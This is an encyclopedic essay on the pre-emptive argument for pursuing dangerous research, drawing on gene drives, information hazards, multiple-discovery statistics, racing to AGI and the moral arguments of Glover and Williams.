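# "Someone Else Will Discover It Anyway": The Argument for Pursuing Dangerous Knowledge First

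## What the argument says

Scientists, governments and companies that do dangerous research often defend it by arguing that others will make the discovery anyway, so it is better to make it first. This is called the pre-emptive argument. It rests on a forecast about what other people will do, a view about who should hold the knowledge, and a moral principle about what a person may do when abstaining would not help.

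The biologist Kevin Esvelt faced the question while working with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He saw that an organism could carry CRISPR in its genome, next to an altered gene. When such an organism mates with a wild one, the offspring inherits one altered copy of the gene and one wild copy. CRISPR then cuts the wild copy, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the alteration along with CRISPR itself. Nearly all descendants end up with the change, compared with about half under ordinary inheritance. Biologists call this a gene drive. It might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but it might also let a single laboratory alter a whole wild species, on purpose or by accident.

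In *We can change the DNA of an entire species — in the wild*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, Esvelt recalled waking up terrified the next day. He wondered whether he could tell anyone, how likely someone else was to discover the same thing, and whether that person would realise what it implied. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he told nobody. Even his adviser, the Harvard geneticist George Church, heard nothing until Esvelt was confident that the technology favoured defence, because a gene drive spreads slowly from parents to offspring, sequencing reveals it, and a second drive can overwrite it. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) recounts that the group consulted experts from several fields and published the design in July 2014, before testing it in the laboratory.

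Two other scientists arrived at the method within months. The science writer Sharon Begley reports in *Gene Drive Gives Scientists Power to Hijack Evolution* that Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, wanted a faster way to breed mutant fruit flies for a study of wing veins. They understood that their method could produce a gene drive. In late December 2014 a batch of flies hatched in which 97 per cent showed the yellow colour that Gantz had introduced. Esvelt had spent weeks tracking down every scientist he thought was working on gene drives, but he had never heard of Gantz or Bier. Gantz had worked alone behind five sets of locked doors, with the flies in a tube inside a tube inside a box. Esvelt still called the confinement "problematic", because other laboratories would imitate it and one of them would eventually have an accident. Gantz and Bier came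 to the method from a problem of their own, but the Harvard design was already in print when Gantz began the experiment, which weakens the case as evidence of independent rediscovery.

Suppose Esvelt had known from the start that another team was close to developing a gene drive, and had thought that team less careful than his own. He could then have made the full pre-emptive argument, that he should press ahead because the gene drive was coming either way and would do less damage if his group had it first.

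### Dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge is true information whose discovery or spread could enable serious harm. Falsehoods can also do harm, but the definition leaves them out because nobody has a reason to race a rival to discover one. In *The Presumptions of Science*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer (1978) asked whether there could be "forbidden" knowledge. He preferred the word "inopportune", meaning knowledge that would be harmful to possess at a given stage of a society's development. On this view, the danger depends partly on when a society acquires the knowledge. For example, a gene drive is a smaller threat to people who already know how to overwrite one.

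The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types he lists recur in disputes about research. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. Bostrom points out that anyone looking for ways to do harm faces a vast search, which a public warning can shorten. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give the example of al-Qaeda, which started a bioterror programme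 because of American concern about bioterrorism. Secrecy may deal with one of these hazards and leave another in place. A laboratory that withholds the sequence of a virus but announces that it has made the virus has still released the idea.

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both good ends and serious harm. A great deal of biology fits that description to some degree, so the label alone settles little. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes something narrower, a quandary that arises when three conditions hold together:

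1. An agent is choosing whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or to spread existing knowledge more widely.
2. People could use that knowledge in both morally desirable and morally undesirable ways.
3. The risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead.

The agent can be a scientist, a journal editor, a policymaker or a government. The pre-emptive argument concerns the third condition, since its purpose is to show that the agent may go ahead despite the risk.

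The pre-emptive argument is easy to confuse with an older reply to the same quandary, which Douglas calls scientific isolationism. This is the view that people may make scientific decisions without morally appraising how others are likely to use the results. He finds a version of it in a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the American atomic bomb: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". A scientist who offers the pre-emptive argument instead accepts that the likely uses count, but claims that her staying out would not prevent the bad ones.

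### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The inevitability premise: if I abstain, someone else will soon make the discovery.
2. The first-discoverer premise: the outcome is better if I discover it before the others do.
3. The permission premise: an act is permissible if abstaining would leave the outcome no better.
4. Conclusion: I may pursue the discovery.

The argument works mainly by changing the comparison used to judge a risky project. Ordinarily, one would compare the world with the discovery to the world without it. The inevitability premise rules out the world without it, so the relevant counterfactual (what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise) becomes a world in which a rival has the knowledge. According to the first-discoverer premise, that world is worse than the one in which I have it. The permission premise then turns this ranking into a moral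 conclusion.

An example with invented figures shows how the first two premises depend on each other. Suppose a discovery does 100 units of harm if a rival makes it first, 80 if I do, and none if nobody makes it. If the rival is certain to succeed, my going ahead prevents 20 units of harm. If the rival has only an even chance, the expected harm of abstaining is 50, so going ahead adds 30. The two choices have equal expected harm when the rival's chance is 80 per cent. More generally, let *p* be the probability that a rival makes the discovery if I abstain, *R* the harm if the rival is first, and *M* the harm if I am. Going ahead does no worse than abstaining when *p* × *R* is at least *M*, or *p* is at least *M*/*R*. So the smaller the advantage of my being first, the closer to certain the rival's success has to be. This calculation omits the benefits of the research and the value of delay.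 The first premise includes the word "soon" because of delay, since a rival who needs twenty years to make the discovery gives the world twenty years without the danger if I abstain.

### An excuse, a positive case and a case for defence

Some people who say "someone else will do it anyway" mean only that their own part changes nothing. This excuse needs the inevitability premise and the permission premise but not the first-discoverer premise, because the speaker need not claim to be wiser or more careful than whoever would take his place. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's weapons scientist, who takes a job because someone else would otherwise fill it, reasons this way. The excuse depends heavily on the permission premise, since the scientist thinks he may do the work because the outcome would be the same if he didn't.

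"Better me than them" is a positive case for doing the research, and it requires the first two premises in full. Bostrom notes that many scientists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. He also describes a subtler version, in which a country that leads in military technology expects its discoveries to leak to its enemies eventually, but keeps researching because it expects a steady stream of new ones to keep it a few steps ahead. Someone who argues this way must prove more about the world than someone who offers only the excuse, but can rely on a weaker moral principle, that an act is permissible when abstaining would make the outcome worse. Even someone who finds the excuse shabby could accept that principle. A researcher who believes her rivals are reckless may go further and conclude that she has a duty to beat them, but this doesn't follow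 from the three premises without a further principle about when people must prevent harm.

A third group wants the knowledge so that they can prepare for its misuse. This version needs only a weaker inevitability premise, since people may want to study a weapon that an enemy only *might* develop. The "someone else" need not be a person, because a dangerous pathogen can also evolve naturally. The first-discoverer premise becomes the claim that early knowledge will help defenders more than the work itself will help an attacker. The permission premise has the same role as in the positive case.

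Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment that some defended on these grounds. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added a gene that affects the immune system to the mousepox virus, and found that the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the obvious worry was that the same change might make smallpox able to overcome its vaccine. Some experts thought the paper had helped security, because it showed that a vaccine alone would be insufficient and prompted work on drugs. Others held that such information about smallpox could only be dangerous.

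A later dispute concerned horsepox, another relative of smallpox, which a team assembled from commercially made fragments of DNA. The researchers said one benefit of the experiment was showing that such a synthesis was possible. The commentary *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* rejects that as a reason for doing the work. The same reasoning could justify many experiments that raise the risk of a pandemic, since each would create a new danger to show that the danger exists. This objection applies to work done only to show that something is possible, and a defender who expected the work to produce a specific countermeasure would have a different answer to it.

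### Discovering, publishing and building

Discovering something, telling others about it and building what it makes possible are separate acts, and the pre-emptive argument can hold for one and fail for another. Douglas's first condition distinguishes creating knowledge from spreading it. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin instead distinguished science from technology. When *Time* magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section, he responded that missile development was technology and engineering, and that the use or misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. One can accept his distinction without accepting his conclusion that scientists need not concern themselves with how knowledge is used.

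Publishing dangerous knowledge requires a separate justification from studying it. A government that studies a pathogen because an enemy may be studying it has a reason to know the result, but not yet a reason to publish it. In the mousepox case, the Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because it thought another group might add such a gene to a contagious virus without considering what could result. Whether "they would find it anyway" supports publishing also depends on who "they" are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, information that is easy to discover can circulate widely, because such people probably have it already or will rediscover it. If the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight can be risky, since many of them would never have reached it on their own.

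Researchers can also publish only part of a finding. Esvelt suggests that the horsepox team could have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine without saying where the virus came from. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin announced it but withheld the genetic sequence, because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. Withholding the sequence limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, their tests indicated that existing antitoxins did work.

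Building something usually takes more than knowledge. Lewis and colleagues observe that even with perfect information, only large, state-like actors could make nuclear weapons. A physicist who correctly predicts that others will soon understand a reaction may therefore be wrong to infer that they will soon have the weapon. In other fields, knowledge is easier to apply. Esvelt told Begley, for example, that the parts for a gene drive would probably cost less than $10,000.

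The three acts do overlap. Bostrom notes that spies obtain blueprints and enemies watch each other's tactics, so a discovery made in secret may not stay secret. Merely showing that something is possible can also encourage others to attempt it. A group that builds a working device still shows its rivals that it can be done, even if the group publishes nothing.

### The wide-adoption claim

When Esvelt found out about the San Diego flies, he could not make gene drives safe by being careful in his own laboratory. He later wrote that just one well-meaning scientist could irretrievably release a hazard of this kind. The general form of this idea is the wide-adoption claim, that restricting research works only if nearly everyone able to do the research takes part in the restriction. If so, unilateral restraint, which means abstaining without assurance that others will, would achieve little.

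Research can also move to another country. The philosopher Matthew Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, considers a ban on growing brain tissue from stem cells and warns that the work might go to a country with more relaxed ethical standards, where the harm could be much worse. The political scientists O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) argue more generally that researchers and firms pursuing technological breakthroughs may relocate to escape national rules.

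People draw two opposite conclusions from this claim. One is that one researcher's restraint is pointless. Amesh Adalja, a biosecurity expert whom Begley interviewed, said that if a terrorist group were working on gene drives, the regulation then under discussion would make no difference. A researcher can say the same of any rival, and then use the wide-adoption claim to support the inevitability premise, arguing that the discovery is coming because the others have not stopped.

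Esvelt drew the other conclusion, that we should secure wide restraint. He stepped up his efforts to get laboratories to agree on specific safety measures, and in July 2015 the journal *Science* published a letter with 27 signatories, including researchers from the only two teams that had reported CRISPR gene drives. The group also recommended guidelines for the authorities that would evaluate new proposals, according to the Wyss Institute, where Esvelt then worked.

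People who call restraint pointless take other researchers' conduct as given, while those who seek agreement think they can change it. In his 2018 paper, Esvelt wrote that companies that make DNA to order screened it for dangerous sequences only voluntarily, and that about 20 per cent of the market went unscreened. He used that figure to argue for universal screening, with boycotts of suppliers that refused and a subsidy of roughly $500 million a year to make screened DNA cheaper than unscreened DNA. A company could instead cite the figure as a reason not to screen, since a customer it turned away could buy elsewhere.

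## Would someone else really discover it?

The main evidence for the inevitability premise is that people working separately have often made the same discovery at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone in 1876 a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, which led Ogburn and Thomas to ask, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010). They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

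In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases. He called a discovery that several people make independently a multiple, and one that only one person makes a singleton. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that singletons "are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". One of his reasons was that scientists usually drop a problem when they read that someone else has solved it, so many apparent singletons would otherwise have become multiples.

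Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are concentrating on the problem. So a scientist who says her discovery is coming anyway has to show both that it has become possible and that other people are working on it.

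More recent work suggests that parallel efforts are common for important inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, drawn from a Wikipedia list of historic inventions. He counted a parallel effort only if its approach could plausibly have worked, and tried to exclude people who had copied the first inventor. He found parallel efforts for 105 inventions, and for 72, or 38 per cent of the total, more than one effort succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Potter thinks this happens because important problems attract many people, who then draw on the same materials and techniques.

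Li, Lin and Wu's *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) searched a database of more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, which are discoveries made independently more than once. They used an index that is high when later papers cite an article but not the earlier work it was based on. They take a high score to mean that the article has displaced its most-cited reference, and they count two articles that displace the same reference as versions of one discovery. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the double helix and a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both displaced an incorrect triple-helix model of DNA. The team applied this test to 12,564 highly cited articles and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

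That conclusion is stronger than the method can support. The team's evidence that the index picks out work on the same problem is that high-scoring articles shared a field with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent expected by chance. But two papers in the same field can overturn the same predecessor without making the same discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) proposes a different measure, but its definition of a simultaneous breakthrough includes cases in which the same authors spread one finding over two papers, and those cases are not evidence of whether a rival would have made the discovery.

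Bostrom makes a more general claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, as it would if civilisation collapsed or gave up research for good. The conjecture covers broad capabilities, so it does not imply that anyone will repeat a particular experiment. It also gives no dates, and Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be pointless if the timing were fixed.

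### What the lists leave out

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiples show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody compiled the lists from a full population of ideas. They omit discoveries that only one person made, and they could not include discoveries that nobody has made. Potter's sample does not exclude inventions made by only one person, but it too is limited to inventions that exist.

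The psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,434 multiples over a decade, argued that chance alone could produce the pattern in these lists. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making a discovery. On average, one will make it, but the chance that they all miss it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. When many people each have a small, independent chance of success, the number who succeed approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of discoverers is *μ*, the chance of exactly *k* discoverers is *μ*^*k* × e^(−*μ*) / *k*!, and the chance of none is e^(−*μ*).

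| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

To apply this to the inevitability premise, let *μ* be the average number of *other* people who would make the discovery if I abstained. The chance that nobody else makes it is 37 per cent if *μ* is 1, 14 per cent if *μ* is 2, and 5 per cent if *μ* is 3. In the earlier example, going ahead broke even when there was an 80 per cent chance that someone else would make the discovery, which requires a *μ* of about 1.6.

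Many discoveries can be multiples, made independently by two or more people, even if the average number of discoverers per possible discovery is low. If the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, about a quarter of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, while more than a third have none. Merton's collection contains 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. In a Poisson distribution with average *μ*, the ratio of triples to doubles is *μ*/3, so his figures imply an average of about 0.85 and a chance of roughly 43 per cent that nobody makes a given discovery. This estimate is rough, since historians may be more likely to notice a discovery that three people claimed than one that two people claimed.

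The Poisson model also assumes that every discovery has the same average number of discoverers. Li and colleagues found that it fits four data sets badly, including Merton's and Simonton's, because some discoveries have far more discoverers than it predicts. One possible reason is that some discoveries are much easier to reach, or attract many more people, than others. Suppose half of all discoveries have an average of 0.2 discoverers and half have 1.8. The overall average is still one, but the chance that nobody makes a discovery picked at random rises from 37 to 49 per cent. Unequal odds would make a few discoveries almost certain to be made again and the rest less likely to be than the overall average suggests.

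### How often researchers get there together

A better method is to start with all the work in a field and count how often two teams did the same thing. Clancy reviews several studies that approximate this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk per project was about 2.5 per cent.

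The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists normally submit a finished structure to a central data bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The records therefore show when two teams were working on the same protein without having seen each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. The figure for patents is much lower. The United States used to hold proceedings when two parties claimed the same invention, and Clancy calculates that these affected about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

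Someone could make a discovery later even if no other team would have finished at the same time. Clancy therefore considers what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it stayed at 2 to 3 per cent a year. The chance that nobody published it within 20 years would then be 54 to 67 per cent. The assumption of a constant annual chance could easily be wrong, because discoveries may become easier as related knowledge grows, or researchers may lose interest in the area.

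These averages don't show the large difference between ordinary ideas and those that researchers expect to matter. Hill and Stein found that proteins likely to earn many citations attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is only 12 per cent. The difference between ordinary and important ideas helps explain why his figures are lower than Potter's, since Potter looked only at inventions that changed history.

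Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once. Wars have provided something a little like a second run by cutting scientists off from each other. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to enemy scientists fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share. Clancy describes research which found that the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. It is less clear that either side lacked the other's major results. The separation was incomplete, and the most important ideas may have crossed the border or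 occurred to people on both sides.

So the premise is strongest for discoveries whose importance people can see in advance. Only some dangerous discoveries are of this kind. Anyone who wanted a fission bomb knew what to work on, but the Australians who altered mousepox were not looking for a way around a vaccine. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, believes that almost all significant technologies have several independent inventors, but says the exceptions often come from an accident or an experimental error. Clancy likewise thinks the ideas most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter offers some evidence against this, since his list includes such inventions and still shows a high rate of independent invention, but he calls the evidence weak because he did not analyze them separately.

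### "Ever" and "soon"

A discovery can be almost certain to come eventually and still be unlikely to come soon. Suppose others would make it at a steady average rate of twice every 20 years. The chance that at least one of them makes it within 20 years is 86 per cent, but the chance within two years is only 18 per cent. The 86 per cent figure is therefore not a good reason to start work this year.

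Discoveries sometimes come long after they become possible. In a post reprinted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg on the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. An idea can also come long before a working device. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it discovered that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926, though he almost certainly could not have built a working version with the materials of his day.

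Under the heading of lack of influence, Douglas asks whether the inevitability premise could justify scientific isolationism. He says he isn't qualified to settle the empirical question, but raises two doubts about whether scientists have so little influence.

His first reason for doubt is that individuals sometimes change the pace of discovery. He cites the voluntary pause in research on the H5N1 influenza virus, which lasted about a year although any participant could have broken it. He suggests that a delay of months or years could be long enough to develop regulations or defences. The pause is good evidence that scientists can affect timing, but weaker evidence that one scientist acting alone can, because the participants had agreed to stop together.

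His second doubt is that small delays may add up. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so a short delay in one area could hold up work in several others, and then in the areas that depend on those. Whether this happens depends on how the discoveries are connected. A later discovery will arrive late if it needs the delayed result and nothing else is holding it up. The delay may have no effect if researchers can reach the later discovery by another route or are already waiting for slower work. Delays can also spread to vaccines and other protective work, so a longer delay is not automatically safer.

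### Technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people have left many valuable technologies undeveloped or greatly slowed their development. If so, strong incentives do not always lead someone to develop a technology. Her examples include human cloning, the genetic modification of human embryos, geoengineering, nuclear power and some medical research. She notes that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A for decades, although the bacterium kills around 500,000 people a year worldwide. Penicillin is her example of a delay without any attempt at restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

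One objection is that many of these examples concern the use of knowledge, not its discovery. Scientists have cloned sheep and other mammals, so they already know much of how to clone a person. The absence of human clones shows that people can choose not to use such knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can avoid acquiring it.

The incentives may also have been weaker than they look. A vaccine can be very valuable to the public without being worth much to the company that would pay for the trials. A government that fears losing a war faces a different kind of pressure. Grace allows that countries may have held back from some weapons partly because the weapons were not very useful. A critic could add that slowing a technology is different from stopping it, and that one defector may be enough to bring it about. Despite wide agreement against editing human embryos for reproduction, the scientist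 He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Grace's list also has the same defect as the lists of multiples, because she chose her cases and did not count how often restraint failed. That matters less for her purpose, since a few good counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that someone always develops a valuable technology. But they do not show how likely restraint is to hold for a particular technology with determined rivals.

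### When the forecast makes itself true

The calculations above treat the chance of a rival's success as fixed, but it can depend on what I do. If I start a programme because I expect my rival to start one, my rival may learn of mine and start one in response. Each of us can then point to the other's programme as proof that the discovery was coming anyway, although perhaps neither of us would have started without fear of the other's programme.

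Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They warn that a country that races to build it may convince others that they have to race too, which would make the belief in a race self-fulfilling. In one illustration, two countries each receive 3 units of benefit if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it receives 3 and the other 0. They stress that the order of these numbers matters more than their size.

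If the rival's chance of racing doesn't depend on what I do, racing is the safer choice in this example, because it is never worse than holding back and is better whenever the rival races. But suppose the rival reacts to my choice, and is certain to race if I do but has only a probability *q* of racing if I hold back. Racing then gives me 1, while holding back gives me an average of 3 × (1 − *q*), which is larger whenever *q* is below two-thirds. So holding back can be better on average even if the rival will probably race anyway.

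Restraint can only influence rivals who notice it and respond to it. A country's restraint is unlikely to reassure a rival who cannot see it. It also gives no reason to think that a terrorist group with its own plans would stop, or that a scientist in another field would not stumble on the same result.

The best evidence for the inevitability premise in a given case is therefore evidence about what particular rivals would do if I abstained. Four kinds of evidence are especially useful:

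- Funding: a rival is paying for this line of work on the scale it requires. A large general research budget is much weaker evidence.
- Skills: the rival has people who can do the difficult steps, along with the equipment and materials they need.
- Intent: the rival wants this result and has reasons for wanting it that do not depend on my programme.
- Progress: the rival has solved some of the intermediate problems, and the remaining ones are likely to take months and not decades.

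Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a similar test to AI. They concluded in 2025 that countries were not yet in a race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for download. These signs can change quickly, so the judgement needs frequent updating.

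A lack of evidence for rivals is hard to interpret, because some work in secret and others are unknown, as the San Diego team was to Esvelt. A rival's visible progress can also make independent discovery seem more likely than it is, if the rival is learning from the person who claims to be racing him. Potter reports that Thomas Hancock apparently began work on his process for vulcanising rubber only after he had obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it, although the two men's processes look like independent discoveries.

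## If someone else would do it, may I?

Suppose I am certain that a rival will make the discovery if I don't. People can rarely be that sure, but even if I were, it would not follow that I may go ahead. That conclusion also requires the permission premise, that an act is permissible if abstaining would not improve the outcome.

One case counts against the premise, and another gives it some support. In the first, a slave trader says that if he gave up the trade, another captain would buy the same captives and treat them the same way. Almost everyone now thinks he acts wrongly, so if his forecast is correct, the premise either is false or needs an exception that covers him. In the second, a chemist who thinks a weapons programme should not exist takes a job there to slow it down, because the next applicant would work harder. Many people would say she may do this, yet a rule strict enough to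 forbid what the trader does, such as "never take part in wrongdoing", seems to forbid what she does too.

### Small differences and no difference

Jonathan Glover defended a version of the premise in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, and that most people would not take the argument seriously from them. He still thinks the argument is very hard for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences to refute.

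Glover separates the claim that my act makes an insignificant difference from the claim that it makes none. An act sometimes seems insignificant only because the problem is so large. A donor may barely reduce a famine and still save a life. Other acts really do have tiny effects. Leaving a heater on during a power shortage may lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody could notice. Glover calls this an effect below the discrimination threshold. An election has an absolute threshold instead. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A vote that doesn't change who wins has no effect on the result.

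To show that unnoticeable effects count, Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits feel some guilt about robbing the village again, so each takes one bean from every plate of 100 beans. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's explanation: "The pleasure derived from one baked bean is below the discrimination threshold." No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but together they have again taken all the food.

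Glover concludes that harm of this kind is divisible. If 100 acts like mine together make a noticeable difference, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. The bandits take 10,000 beans in the second raid, so each is responsible for 100 beans, or one full lunch, as he was the week before. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes for an ethics course, records a student's objection that a person's share is often too small to make the act wrong. Each person in Los Angeles, for example, pollutes the air only slightly. Another student thought Glover was only trying to show that such acts are not harmless, which the bandit example does show.

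The principle of divisibility does not apply to a scientist whom someone else would replace. Suppose a 101st bandit waits outside the village and takes the place of anyone who stays at home. The 100 plates are then emptied even if one bandit stays at home, whereas without the replacement his absence would have left one bean on each. We could still say that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the raid, but that fraction would no longer measure how much food he could have saved by staying away.

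### What if everyone did it?

A common answer to the weapons scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doubts that this helps, and draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the result depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the description has to include the facts that affect the outcome, so we should ask what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The weapons would be no worse than if they had all refused, which supports the scientist's original argument.

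Some philosophers have tried to leave facts about other people's conduct out of the description of an act. Glover replies that this can lead to much worse outcomes. For example, a state in a nuclear stand-off might decide to disarm because it would be good if every state did, and then be the only one that disarms.

He also rejects an appeal to fairness. If eight people offer to push a car up a hill, one who doesn't push makes the work harder for the rest, but a voter who stays home doesn't make voting harder for anyone. The Pomona College notes object that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. This may be right about voting, but it doesn't apply to the weapons scientist, who isn't relying on other people to refuse. The objection applies better to a scientist who breaks a moratorium to get ahead of colleagues who are observing it.

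### Side effects and spirals

Glover has more hope for an answer based on side effects. If I take the weapons job, the applicant I displace does something else, so we have to compare both careers. I might have found socially useful work, while the other applicant may not have been looking for any. My choice may also influence colleagues. An applicant who fails to get the job will probably just complain about the shortage of posts, but a scientist who turns it down on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Science for Peace, a Canadian campaign group, similarly argues in a discussion of pledges for scientists that their responsibility is "not merely to get somebody else's name than one's own attached to the job", which may be all that a silent refusal achieves.

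Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Similarly, each scientist's refusal might make the next one easier, until the laboratory struggled to fill its posts. Nobody can say where such a spiral would start or how fast it would grow, but a small chance of a large effect still counts. If my refusal had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a movement that prevented 10,000 deaths, it would prevent ten deaths on average.

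Side effects and spirals count against taking the job because they mean that refusing would make a difference. They don't refute the permission premise, which applies only where abstaining would leave the outcome no better. Glover accepts this. He describes a scientist with little influence on his colleagues, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, and allows that side effects might favour this scientist taking the job. Where side effects are too weak to defeat the argument, Glover thinks we should accept it. He adds that "the fact sometimes should not be publicized", since people who reason carelessly or in their own favour could do a great deal of damage with it.

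A consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their outcomes) would ask what the slave trader's ships, money and good name add to the trade, and whether his leaving would make it harder for others to continue. On those grounds, a consequentialist would probably condemn any real trader. But if someone else would do exactly the same in the trader's place, Glover's position implies that he would do nothing wrong by sailing. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the position.

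The chemist who wants to slow the work does not need the permission premise, because she expects to improve the outcome. Suppose 20 equally productive chemists would finish a weapon in ten years. If she works at half speed, the team loses 2.5 per cent of its output and finishes about three months late. If she refuses and the laboratory takes six months to fill the post, it finishes about nine days late. Joining delays the weapon more than refusing in this example, but she has to deceive her colleagues for ten years to gain three months. She could cause a longer delay in a post where her slowness held up everyone else's work.

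Glover considers someone very like her, who takes the job partly for the money and works just hard enough to avoid being fired. He warns that constant lying is hard to confine to one part of a life. Such a person may also come to feel disgusted with himself despite his reasons for taking the job, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to act morally at all.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a different objection in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife has to support the family while they struggle to look after small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older man replies that the laboratory will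 carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

George's refusal would make the outcome worse, so a utilitarian thinks he should take the job, not just that he may. Williams believed this was the wrong answer. A utilitarian holds George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. George must therefore set aside a conviction at the centre of his life whenever another person's plans change the calculation. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions that make him who he is.

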